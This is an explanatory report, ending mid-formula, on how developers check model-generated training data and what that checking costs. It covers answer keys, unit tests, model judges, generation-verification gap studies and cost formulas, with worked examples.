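# Verifying synthetic training data: does checking generated data cost less than producing it?

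## What is synthetic training data, and how is it checked?

Synthetic training data is material that a model has written, wholly or in part, and that developers use to train a model. It may be a web page reworded as questions and answers, a worked solution to a maths problem, a program, or a record of an AI agent's attempt at a task. Developers used to train language models almost entirely on human-written text, most of it from the web. The supply of that text is levelling off, and it contains little of some things that developers now want models to learn, such as long explicit reasoning. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic data "a standard component" of training.

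The data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text for Trinity Large, a model from the company Arcee AI, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). The finished data mix contained 20 trillion tokens.

A model trained on another model's output can learn that model's mistakes, so many developers check generated examples before using them for training. The generator is the model that produces the candidate examples, and the verifier is the program, model or person that accepts or rejects them. When one model's output is used to train another, the first is called the teacher and the second the student, though a single model can be both.

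### Where synthetic data enters training

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token in a text. Developers train the model by adjusting these numbers, usually in stages.

Pre-training comes first and uses the most text. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The chip company NVIDIA used 20 trillion tokens for the model it describes in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), choosing the first 15 trillion for breadth and the last 5 trillion for quality. Synthetic data at this stage is mostly rephrased web text. A generator receives a page and an instruction. One instruction that Niklaus and colleagues tested begins "Rewrite the document as a clear, step-by-step tutorial", and another asks for a mathematical word problem with its solution. Of DatologyAI's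 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text and about 0.8 trillion were code.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with a response worth imitating. This stage uses worked solutions, code and agent records. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA collected 3.7 million maths samples, excluding proofs, with responses from models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 3.5 million solutions to competitive programming problems. It also collected about 370,000 conversations in which a DeepSeek model typed commands into a live computer terminal, received the output and carried on. The full record of an agent's steps on one task is called a trajectory.

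In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The synthetic data is the model's own output, generated anew at each step, and the reward comes from the verifier. NVIDIA's model made sixteen attempts at each task. For one of its teachers, a specialist in software engineering, the model edited a code repository over many turns, and a verifier then ran tests the model could not see and returned a pass or a fail.

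Recipes differ in which training stages they include. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, adds a stage of preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes an extreme case. Its corpus of almost 80 billion tokens is wholly synthetic, generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The text already includes instructions and reasoning, so the models go through no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

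### One problem, eight solutions

The question "What is 16/64?" is far easier than any a developer would use today, but it can illustrate most of what can happen with a harder problem.

The developer sends the question to the generator eight times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the attempts differ. Suppose four solutions divide the top and bottom by 16 and end with 1/4. A fifth does the same but writes the result as 0.25. A sixth crosses out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, which is not a valid step, but also arrives at 1/4. The last two make arithmetic errors and end with 1/3 and 1/8.

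A program then extracts the final answer from each solution, compares it with the stored answer, 1/4, and keeps only the solutions that match. The developer fine-tunes the student on the question paired with each remaining solution. This procedure is called rejection sampling fine-tuning, as defined in *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026). According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), it is appealing because a model can produce a dataset better than its own average response.

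In an experiment in *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), researchers selected 32,737 hard maths problems, each of which a small maths model had solved at most once in four tries. They had the same model attempt each problem eight more times, producing about 262,000 solutions, and fine-tuned it on the correct ones.

That works only when the answer is already known, and most of the problems in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on the model of that name, had no known answer. The developers again generated eight solutions to each problem, and a separate model extracted the final answers. If the most frequent answer appeared in at least half of the solutions, they kept the solutions that gave it; otherwise they dropped the problem. Our fraction would pass, since five of the eight solutions end with 1/4, or six if the program counts 0.25 as the same number.

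A developer can repeat the cycle, using the retrained student as the next generator. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this loop "generate-verify-retrain" and studies whether verification prevents model collapse, the decline that can follow when models train on earlier models' output.

### The kinds of check

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts reasoning data by what can verify it: a program, an environment in which an agent acts, or somebody's judgement. Developers use roughly seven kinds of check, often several in a row.

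- An answer key holds the known result, and a program compares the generated answer with it. A verifier that has the true answer or a human reference in hand is an oracle verifier.
- Unit tests run a generated program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. For code that runs on graphics chips, NVIDIA checked that each candidate compiled and computed the right numbers, then timed the survivors and retained the fastest.
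- A proof checker, such as the one built into the programming language Lean, goes through a formal proof step by step and accepts it only if every step follows.
- Agreement among several samples stands in for a missing answer key, as in the AliceAI case. It fails when the generator repeats one mistake, and *Beyond Rejection Sampling* found maths problems on which a model was usually wrong and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time.
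- A model can act as judge, either by grading one response against instructions or by picking the best of several. NVIDIA used a judge to filter science examples for format and quality of reasoning, and a reward model, which scores responses, to choose among candidate chat replies.
- A quality classifier gives a text a score without working through its content. Niklaus and colleagues used one that rates web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and they applied it to the pages before rephrasing.
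- Human review puts a person in the verifier's place, for every example or for a sample. When NVIDIA translated safety data into six languages, a program translated each example back into English and dropped those that had drifted too far from the original, about 10–15% per language. People then looked only at the highest- and lowest-scoring translations, to see whether the program was removing the right ones.

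### What a check tests, and how it errs

A match with the answer key shows that the final answer is right but not that the reasoning is sound, which is why the solution that crossed out the sixes passed this check. Catching such an error requires checking the steps, with a proof checker if the solution is formal and otherwise with a model or a person. Long reasoning still needs this check because, as Li and colleagues point out, a long chain of reasoning can rationalise an answer that the model reached in some other way.

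A third property is usefulness for training, which depends on the student model as much as on the example. Li and colleagues note that the same problem can be too hard for one model, instructive for a second and already mastered by a third. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the developers of Olmo 3 discarded reinforcement learning prompts that their model already solved too often to learn from. In the AliceAI experiments, removing solutions longer than 8,000 tokens hurt the trained model substantially, while removing short ones did no harm.

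For agents, success is even less of a guarantee that the data is useful. NVIDIA filtered its software trajectories for habits it did not want the student to copy, such as editing code without ever running a test or leaving debugging statements in the final version, even where the agent had completed the task. But Li and colleagues warn that keeping only clean successes can remove the failures, retries and recoveries from which a student could learn which step mattered.

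Any check can make two kinds of error. It can reject a good example or accept a bad one. Many false rejections have trivial causes. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports that an early version of its answer rule rejected responses that printed "Answer: 36" in bold type. *RoiRL* (2025) passed answers through algebra software before comparing them, so that equivalent forms such as 0.5 and ½ would match. Answer keys can also be wrong, which leads to both kinds of error. In a sample of 200 maths problems in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), the stored answer matched the output of the reference solution's code in only 93% of cases.

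Four numbers describe a generator and its verifier, and all four depend on what counts as right. A crude verifier that accepts only the exact characters "1/4" would keep five of the eight solutions above: four sound ones and the one that reached 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

| Measure | If a right final answer is enough | If the reasoning must be sound too |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p): share of all outputs that are wrong | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
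| True acceptance rate (φ): share of right outputs kept | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| False acceptance rate (ψ): share of wrong outputs kept | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Precision: share of kept examples that are right | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The verifier made the same decisions in both columns, but nothing it kept is bad by the first standard and a fifth is bad by the second. An accuracy figure for a check therefore means little unless the reader knows which standard it is based on.

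### Cheaper in what sense?

People who work with synthetic data often assume that checking it is easier than producing it. According to *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, from the news site Transformer, for example, people find it hard to write good new examples from scratch, while verifying examples from an AI is "comparatively straightforward". That may well be true, but it compares a person's checking with a person's writing. For a developer who already has a generator, producing examples is cheap too, so the comparison is different. Checking could be "cheaper" in at least three senses.

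One comparison is the cost per item, which sets the cost of checking one candidate against the cost of generating it. In the fraction example, comparing eight short strings with a key takes almost no compute compared with generating eight solutions. Having a judge model or a mathematician read every line of every solution costs much more. Sometimes the two costs cannot be separated. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* puts the generation of synthetic data for Olmo 3 at about 4.9 million GPU hours, including the work of finding prompts that were too easy. The only way to learn whether a prompt is too easy for a model is to have the model try it, so that check consists of more generation.

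The cost per usable item is the total cost of generating and checking the data, divided by the number of good examples that remain. A high rejection rate raises it considerably. In the last stage of the AliceAI pipeline, filters for agreement, code, language and duplicates removed about 97% of the 29 million problems that entered. Any cost incurred for every problem entering that stage is therefore about 33 times as high per problem kept.

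Developers ultimately want a better trained model, so the third measure is the cost per unit of improvement in that model. It can reverse the conclusions drawn from the other two. The AliceAI developers also tried a check that seemed to take little work. Some source documents already contained an answer, so they extracted it and rejected every solution that disagreed. The trained model got worse, since this kind of filter can discard correct solutions. Filtering by agreement among the eight samples did help, and the exact threshold made little difference.

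## Why should checking be easier than producing, and does that hold for language models?

The belief that checking is easier than producing comes largely from computer science, where it has a precise meaning for some problems. In a sudoku puzzle, the solver fills in a partly completed grid so that no digit repeats in any row, column or block. Finding a solution can mean trying many combinations, but checking a finished grid takes one pass through the rows, columns and blocks, plus a comparison with the original digits. As grids get larger, the work of checking grows modestly, while the work of solving the hardest puzzles grows far faster under every known method.

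Factoring a number is also harder than checking its proposed factors. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, John D. Cook (2024) imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and giving someone else the product. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but anyone can test a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying. Much of the internet's security depends on this difference.

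P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most experts believe that NP contains problems outside P, which would mean that some solutions are harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it.

We would still learn little about everyday tasks from a proof that P ≠ NP. NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the comparison leaves out tasks where checking is hard. It also concerns how the work grows in the hardest cases, whereas a developer deals with ordinary cases of a particular size. Even in mathematics, some claims are hard to check. Cook points out that one example proves that a solution exists, but someone who reports that there is none may not have looked hard enough.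 Sometimes the producer can supply a certificate, which is extra evidence that makes the check quick. For some optimisation problems, a large computer can find the best solution and a phone can then use the certificate to confirm that no other solution is better.

If a question has one right answer and the checker can solve it, checking needs at most about as much work as solving. The checker can solve the question from scratch and compare its answer with the proposed one.

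### Which tasks are easier to check

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) compares how hard many kinds of tasks are to do and to check. Some are much quicker to check. A team of engineers may need years to write a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Answering a question from BrowseComp, a set of research questions, can require searching hundreds of websites, but a direct search can often confirm a given answer. Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and some data-processing programs take as long to follow as to write. There are also tasks that take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but a trial of its benefits would last years.

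How hard these examples are to check depends on which property the checker cares about. A layperson can see that Instagram displays photos but not whether it leaks passwords. The essay takes longer to check than to write because its author did not establish the facts. An author who had confirmed every statement would have spent at least as long as the fact-checker, so the ceiling on the effort of checking still holds. Language models are in the position of the careless essayist, because a page of false statements takes a model about as much compute as a page of true ones. The compute spent on generation therefore covers only producing a candidate, and checking it may require work that the generator skipped.

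The most useful point in Wei's account for training data is that people can make checking easier than producing by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes answers to competition maths problems trivial to check, and good test cases save a reviewer from reading code line by line. Preparation sometimes helps less. A list of famous Dutch footballers would help to check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but many answers would still need research.

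Preparing an answer key also takes work, but the same key serves every attempt at the problem. If an expert needs an hour to establish the answer, that adds an hour of work for a single generated solution, but less than four minutes per solution for sixteen. The saving disappears if the developer also generates new problems, because each one needs its own key or a substitute, such as the agreement among samples in the AliceAI case.

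Wei goes on to propose a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties make a task verifiable in this sense:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Solutions can be ranked by how good they are, and not merely passed or failed.

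A packing puzzle, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size, has all five. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems of this kind by proposing solutions and keeping those that score best.

Only the second and third properties are about cost. Agreement and a close link to quality determine whether the verdict is right, and a ranking gives the model more to learn from than a pass or a fail. The standard of a few seconds is also absolute, so a judge model may be quick enough for training and still use more compute than the generator spent on the text. As evidence for the law, Wei observes that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to verify. But Wei also says that a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so popular benchmarks include few hard cases that could count against the law.

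### The case against a general rule

Checking is not always easier than producing, as a counterexample from computability theory shows. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

Factoring also provides a case where checking is harder than producing. Multiplying two large primes takes an instant, but someone who receives only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, and may have to find them.

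Examples that are hard to check do no harm if there are plenty of easy ones, because a customer can reject the hard ones. Someone who wants a program that stops can return any program that does not obviously stop and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof. Someone who wants a product of two primes can insist on receiving the primes as well. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches high can ask for one a foot high, to avoid having to measure a borderline pile to a fraction of a millimetre.

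This works well for someone who needs one working program, but less well for someone assembling training data. Each program the checker sends back requires another generation, so a strict standard shifts some of the work of checking to the generator. It also changes what the dataset contains. It is easy to tell that a program without loops will stop, but a student model trained only on such programs would learn little about loops.

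A more serious difficulty is that a producer needs only one good example, whereas a checker must judge every input correctly, including inputs designed to deceive it. In computer security, for example, an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere in a program, so a reviewer has to cover all of it. However, a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, so one model could search for flaws while a person or another model confirms them. This deals with the flaws that the search finds, but does not show that none remain. Flaws that everyone misses are never recorded, so a shortage of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare.

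When a developer keeps the candidates that a verifier scores highest, they keep the errors that the verifier cannot detect along with the right answers. This happens even when a model is writing maths solutions with no intent to deceive anyone. One round of filtering applies this selection once. Reinforcement learning applies it at every step and adjusts the generator to produce more of whatever passes, so a verifier that is good enough for filtering may fail as a source of reward.

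### Costly checks and undefined standards

A task can also be hard to check because its criteria are not well defined. Suppose a model is instructed to rewrite a web page as a clear, step-by-step tutorial. A careful reader might need twenty minutes to check whether the page supports every statement in the tutorial, but that question has a definite answer, and the developer could reduce the work by using better tools or checking only a sample. Clarity depends on the reader, so two careful readers may disagree about it without either making a mistake. More compute will not resolve this until someone defines "clear", and a rule simple enough to apply may leave out much of what the developer wanted.

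Checking the diet takes a lot of work, but a long trial can give an answer once researchers have chosen an outcome to measure. Checking whether a training example is useful can be similar. A developer can define usefulness as the improvement in a student model's test score, but then has to train the student to measure it.

A check can cost very little even when its standard is undefined, since any judge model will readily return a score for clarity. But there is no fact for the score to match, so the developer cannot work out an error rate until there is an agreed standard.

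### Measuring a model's judgement of its own work

Even for a problem with a large asymmetry, it is an empirical matter whether a language model can do the checking. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how far a model's own judgements could improve its output. Let J(f) be the average quality of the responses from a generator f, which for a maths test is the share with the right answer. A verifier g scores each response, and the scores determine how much weight the response receives. In the simplest case, responses above a threshold count and the others do not. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in average quality:

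gap(f, g) = J(f, weighted by g's scores) − J(f)

If the same model is both f and g, the gap is how much better the responses it accepts are, on average, than the full set it generated. A negative gap means that filtering lowered the average quality.

For a single question and a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the gap follows from the measures introduced with the fraction example. It is the precision minus the share of outputs that were right to begin with:

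gap = precision − (1 − p) = p(1 − p)(φ − ψ) / [φ(1 − p) + ψp]

So the gap is positive when the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones (φ > ψ), and zero when it accepts both equally often. If the generator itself had made the crude verifier's decisions in the fraction example, its gap on sound reasoning would have been 80% (four of five) minus 62.5% (five of eight), or 17.5 percentage points.

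A generator that is already right 99% of the time cannot gain more than one percentage point, however good its judgement. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap. They divide the gain on each question by the largest possible gain on that question, then average the results. In the fraction example, the largest possible gain is 37.5 points, so the relative gap is about 47%.

The experiments covered seven families of open models: three generations of Qwen, three of Llama, and Yi-1.5. All were base models, meaning that they had been through pre-training but not the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Each model wrote 128 responses to every question and then judged each response once. The researchers tried four ways of judging:

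- In multiple choice, the score was the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct" as against "Incorrect".
- In the binary version of chain-of-thought judging, the model wrote a short justification and then a verdict of correct or incorrect.
- In the scored version, it wrote a justification and then a mark from 1 to 10.
- In a tournament, the model compared responses in pairs, and the winners went through to the next round.

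The results for the Qwen-2 family show how much the gap depends on the task. The maths column uses the binary chain-of-thought verdict on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The trivia column uses multiple choice, and the sudoku column uses chain-of-thought judging on 4 × 4 puzzles. Each cell gives the accuracy before filtering, then the gap in percentage points.

| Model size (parameters) | School maths | Trivia | Sudoku |
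|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2%, +0.2 | 6.5%, −0.1 | 0.7%, −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8%, +1.3 | 13.9%, 0.0 | 0.6%, 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4%, +2.4 | 29.1%, +0.8 | 2.1%, −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 81.7%, +2.5 | 41.5%, +0.3 | 8.8%, +17.0 |

On maths, the smallest models gained little or nothing from judging their own answers under most methods, even though they solved some of the problems. One exception was the smallest Qwen-2 model, which gained 3 to 5 points with multiple choice when it kept its highest-scoring answers to each question, but lost 6.6 points when one strict threshold was used for all questions. Multiple choice also lowered the score of a larger model, Qwen-1.5 with 14 billion parameters, by 5.6 points under one setting. Chain-of-thought judging was more consistent, and every medium-sized and large model gained from it.

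The absolute gap showed no clear trend with pre-training compute, but the relative gap grew with it under some methods. With the binary verdict, the relative gap rose from 0.4% in the smallest Qwen-2 model to 4.5%, 16.5% and 20.2% in the larger ones. Song and colleagues conjecture that, under a suitable method, each tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap. That amount varies between model families. When they tested models with further training as assistants, the pattern disappeared in two Qwen families and held in Llama-2, for which they had only three models. The finding applies to base models from 2023 and 2024 and is not a reliable way to predict how well a present-day assistant will judge.

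Sudoku is a textbook example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve, yet, surprisingly, most of the models could not improve their answers by checking them. A short program could check a 4 × 4 grid without error, but a language model has to carry out the same steps in text, comparing each digit with the puzzle and then going through the rows, columns and blocks, and it can make a mistake at any step. Song and colleagues suggest that the pre-training data contained many marked maths answers but few marked sudokus, though they offer this explanation after the fact. The largest Qwen-2 model gained strikingly from checking but still reached only about 26% accuracy, so even with a large gap, most of the answers it accepted were wrong.

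Song and colleagues also had one model judge another's work. The gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator, presumably because a stronger generator makes mistakes that are harder to spot. Using a small model to check a large one would save compute, but it did not always produce a positive gap.

The benefit of checking shrank with repetition. When Qwen-1.5 models were repeatedly trained on the answers they had accepted, the gap on school maths fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The answers also lost variety, as the share of questions with at least one right answer among many attempts fell. This suggests that the models were settling on wrong answers that their own checks did not catch. Filtering with the true answers instead prevented this loss of variety. In the tournaments, the gain from each further round also generally shrank, because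 the remaining answers were increasingly those that benefited from the judge's errors.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that checking facts is less simple than the near-zero gaps on trivia suggest. Those gaps seem to make sense, because a second look should add nothing if a model did not pick up the fact in training. But people often recognise a name that they could not have recalled, and the study tested whether something similar happens in language models. It separates factual gaps from computational ones, as in sudoku, and from aesthetic ones, where a person or model can recognise fine writing without being able to produce it.

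Since nobody can tell how often a real fact appeared in a large model's training data, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained two sizes of model from each of four open families on ten paraphrases of every fact. Throughout training, they tested whether the models could supply the answer, confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. With more training the gap usually closed, but for one small model it never did. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

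That durability was a drawback when a fact was updated. After training on sentences that gave a new answer, the models produced the new answer and stopped producing the old one, but when asked to verify the answers, they accepted both. A developer who uses such a model to filter factual text could therefore let outdated statements through.

Commercial models were also better at checking real facts than at producing them, by a similar margin. For scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the right result 50% of the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones (the true acceptance rate) and 12% of the wrong ones (the false acceptance rate). This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of checking, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and almost no basketball scores. The gap remained when the models reasoned more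 before answering. Smaller versions of the commercial models had wider gaps. They lost more of their ability to reject wrong statements than to accept right ones, and rejecting wrong statements is more useful for a filter.

These results are compatible with the trivia column above because the wrong answers came from different sources. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the wrong answers themselves, as if a user had asked about them. A model's own mistakes were plausible enough for it to generate, so they should be harder for it to reject. The choice of wrong answer also mattered in another experiment, in which Davidson and colleagues asked commercial models whether a song had held a certain position in the American charts in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting the song that held that position a week earlier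 or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. The high rejection rate for basketball scores therefore does not show how well a model would filter its own output, which Davidson and colleagues did not test.

### Better judgement and its price

Different judges can have different weaknesses. Song and colleagues found that their methods of judging often disagreed, and that keeping only answers that passed several methods usually increased the gap. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) takes this much further with Weaver, a system that combines 33 imperfect verifiers, a mix of judge models and reward models with up to 72 billion parameters each.

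Averaging the verifiers' scores works poorly because some verifiers are much more accurate than others. Weaver gives more weight to the better ones, and it estimates their accuracy mostly without knowing the right answers. It first converts all scores into yes-or-no votes and discards the least informative verifiers. Then it measures how often each pair agrees. If two verifiers make errors independently, they agree more often than chance only to the extent that both are accurate. With enough pairs, these agreement rates yield an estimate of each verifier's accuracy. Weaver needs right answers for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate what share of the responses are correct. Finally, it combines the votes into a probability that each response is correct.

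The assumption of independence is only approximately true because models share some biases, especially on hard questions. Each additional verifier also helped less as the group grew.

In the main test, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters wrote 100 responses to each question in four sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions, and each method had to choose one response. The average accuracies were:

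| Method of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first response | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Oracle verifier, which picks a right response whenever there is one | 91.9% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 86.7% with a single response. The generator had therefore produced right answers to most of the questions it seemed to fail, and better checking of its answers was enough to find them.

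Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the term "generation-verification gap" in almost the opposite sense from Song and colleagues. They mean the difference between the oracle's result and the actual verifier's, so a large gap means the verifier is failing to recognise right answers. By their definition, Weaver's gap was 4.2 points, compared with 19.7 for choosing the most common answer. By the definition used elsewhere in this report, a better verifier makes the gap larger.

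Neither definition takes account of compute, so a model can be much better at judging solutions than at writing them and still use more compute to judge. A language model does roughly the same arithmetic for each token it reads as for each token it writes. A judge of the same size as the generator must read the problem and the whole solution before giving even a one-word verdict, and that reading takes about as much arithmetic as writing the solution did. Reading is quicker because the hardware can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but must write new ones one at a time. Judging takes more compute if the judge writes out its reasoning first. It also takes more in a tournament, which needs 31 comparisons, each of two full solutions, to reduce 32 responses to one.

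With all its verifiers, Weaver used 35.35 exaFLOPs per question (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a small model, with about 400 million parameters, to imitate the verifiers' combined verdict, which reduced the figure to 1.01 exaFLOPs. They report that the small model added only 0.57% to the compute used to generate the responses. These numbers are consistent if both totals include generation, which would then account for about 1 exaFLOP. On that reading, the full set of verifiers used about 34 times as much compute as generating the hundred responses, and the small model used less than a hundredth as much as generation. This would also explain how the small model could save 99.97% of the verification compute, as the researchers state, but only about 97% of the total.

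The small model retained about 98% of Weaver's accuracy, so a judgement that required many verifiers can be approximated with much less computation. But the researchers first needed the full set of verifiers to label the small model's training examples, and they tested the model on questions from the same sets that had supplied those examples. They also used Weaver to choose answers, not to select training data, so the effect on a student model is unknown. If a developer had millions of similar solutions to filter, the initial labelling would add little work per solution, as writing an answer key does. The developer might have to repeat that labelling for a new kind of problem.

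## How is the cost of one usable example worked out?

Suppose generating an answer costs 1 cent and 30% of answers are right. A developer then needs about 3.3 attempts, or 3.3 cents, to get a right one. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation, the price of an attempt divided by the success rate, to compare language models with each other and with human experts.

The ratio is enough when it costs nothing to tell which attempt succeeded. A developer building a dataset usually has to pay for that too. Let g be the cost of generating one candidate and v the cost of checking it. The developer checks right and wrong candidates alike, so each one costs g + v. A share 1 − p of them are right, and the verifier keeps a share φ of those, so a share (1 − p)φ of all candidates end up as right examples in the dataset. If the developer also spends a fixed sum F on building the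 check, and finishes with N right examples, then

cost per right example kept = (g + v) / ((1 − p)φ) + F/N

The false acceptance rate, ψ, does not appear in this formula. A "verifier" that accepted everything would have φ = 1 and v = 0, and would give the lowest cost of all, along with every wrong answer. The cost therefore means little without the precision beside it:

precision = (1 − p)φ / ((1 − p)φ + pψ)

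### The same check on an easier and a harder task

In an invented example, a developer generates 1,000 answers at 1 cent each and checks them with a program at 0.1 cent each. The program keeps 95% of the right answers (φ = 0.95) and 5% of the wrong ones (ψ = 0.05). The program already exists, so F is zero. The generator is wrong 70% of the time on the easier task and 98% of the time on the harder one.

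| | Easier task (p = 0.70) | Harder task (p = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers: generated, kept | 300, 285 | 20, 19 |
| Wrong answers: generated, kept | 700, 35 | 980, 49 |
| Precision | 89% | 28% |
| Cost per answer kept | 3.4 cents | 16 cents |
| Cost per right answer kept | 3.9 cents | 58 cents |

The developer spends $11 on each task and uses the same program for both, but most of the answers it keeps on the harder task are wrong. The check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by φ/ψ, which is 19 here. The odds rise from 3:7 to 57:7 on the easier task, but only from 1:49 to 19:49 on the harder one. To match the easier task's 89% precision on the harder task, the program would have to accept about 0.24% of wrong answers instead of 5%.

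Generating more answers would not help, because the developer would get more of the same mixture. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same precision formula for systems that draw many answers to a question and submit one that the verifier accepts. Such a system's chance of submitting a right answer cannot exceed the verifier's precision on that question, however many answers it draws.

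The last two rows of the table differ because the cost per answer kept also counts the wrong answers that were kept. Published figures often use that measure. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025), a paper on synthetic laboratory images, reports a cost of about 2.25 cents per accepted image, from a batch of 3,600 candidates that cost $68. This figure is close to the cost per correct image only if the filter accepts few wrong ones.

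The example also assumes that φ and ψ stay fixed, but with real verifiers they vary. Iyengar compared 17 generators on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, counting a program as wrong if it failed a larger set of tests. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. So when a developer switches to a stronger generator, p falls but ψ may rise, and the old error rates no longer apply. Iyengar could remove this effect for reward models by resetting the pass mark for each generator, but that isn't possible with tests that only pass or fail a program.

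### When one check costs more than one answer

If a person checks the answers to the easier task for $2 each, with the same error rates as the program, generation still costs $10 in total, but checking costs $2,000, and each right answer kept costs $7.05. A person who never made a mistake would lower this only to $6.70. These prices are plausible. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts the cost of an example written and labelled by a model at 1 to 2 cents, and estimates the cost of a human-annotated one at $1.30 to $1.55.

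With checks this expensive, spending more on generation can lower the total cost. If a stronger model charged 10 cents per answer and was wrong only 30% of the time, each right answer would cost $3.16, less than half as much, because the person would read fewer bad ones. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery with AI, describes how the amount of checking a developer can afford determines how fast work proceeds when verification costs much more than generation.

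Automatic checks can also cost more than the answers they check, even when each judgement is easy. Comparing eight short answers to find the most common one takes almost no work, but the developer has to generate all eight. If the developer wants only one solution per problem, generating the other seven counts as the cost of checking, so v = 7g. The AliceAI developers avoided most of this cost by keeping every solution that gave the most common answer. Erol and colleagues found that majority voting, and having a model revise its own answer, rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the expense.

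A judge that reasons before its verdict may write more than the generator did. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measure the total compute for S solutions, each verified V times by a model of the same size, as

compute = S(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of one verification divided by the length of one solution, and the unit is the compute for one solution. For a judge trained to explain its verdicts, they allowed verifications up to twice as long as a solution, so λ = 2. They ran up to 32 verifications per solution and averaged the verdicts, which brings the checking to 64 times the cost of the solution. At the invented price of 1 cent per answer, and with φ unchanged, a right answer to the easier task would cost $2.28. The formula also counts only the tokens that the model writes, so it leaves out the work of reading the solution.

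Repeated revision multiplies the costs of both generation and checking. In *SLS-BENCH*, Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl (2026) built synthetic computer logs and summaries of system failures with a loop in which a model proposes an item, a verifier lists its faults and the model revises it. They allowed up to 20 rounds and accepted an item only after it passed several checks in a row. When they accepted items after a single pass, the items often failed when checked again, usually because of real faults. When they required ten passes, the late failures often occurred because the verifier read the rules too strictly.

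That strictness also rejects good items. If a sound item passes any one check 95% of the time, and the checks err independently, it passes ten in a row about 60% of the time. In a loop, each needless failure triggers another revision and more checks. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a more modest loop for producing reference answers, limited to five rounds. Fewer than 3% of the items still failed after that, and the developers discarded them.

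### A cheap check before a costly one

A developer can reduce the cost by running a cheap check on every candidate and a costly one only on some of them, an arrangement called a cascade. If the cheap check costs v₁, the costly one v₂, and a share s of the candidates go on to the second stage, the average checking cost per candidate is

v = v₁ + s·v₂

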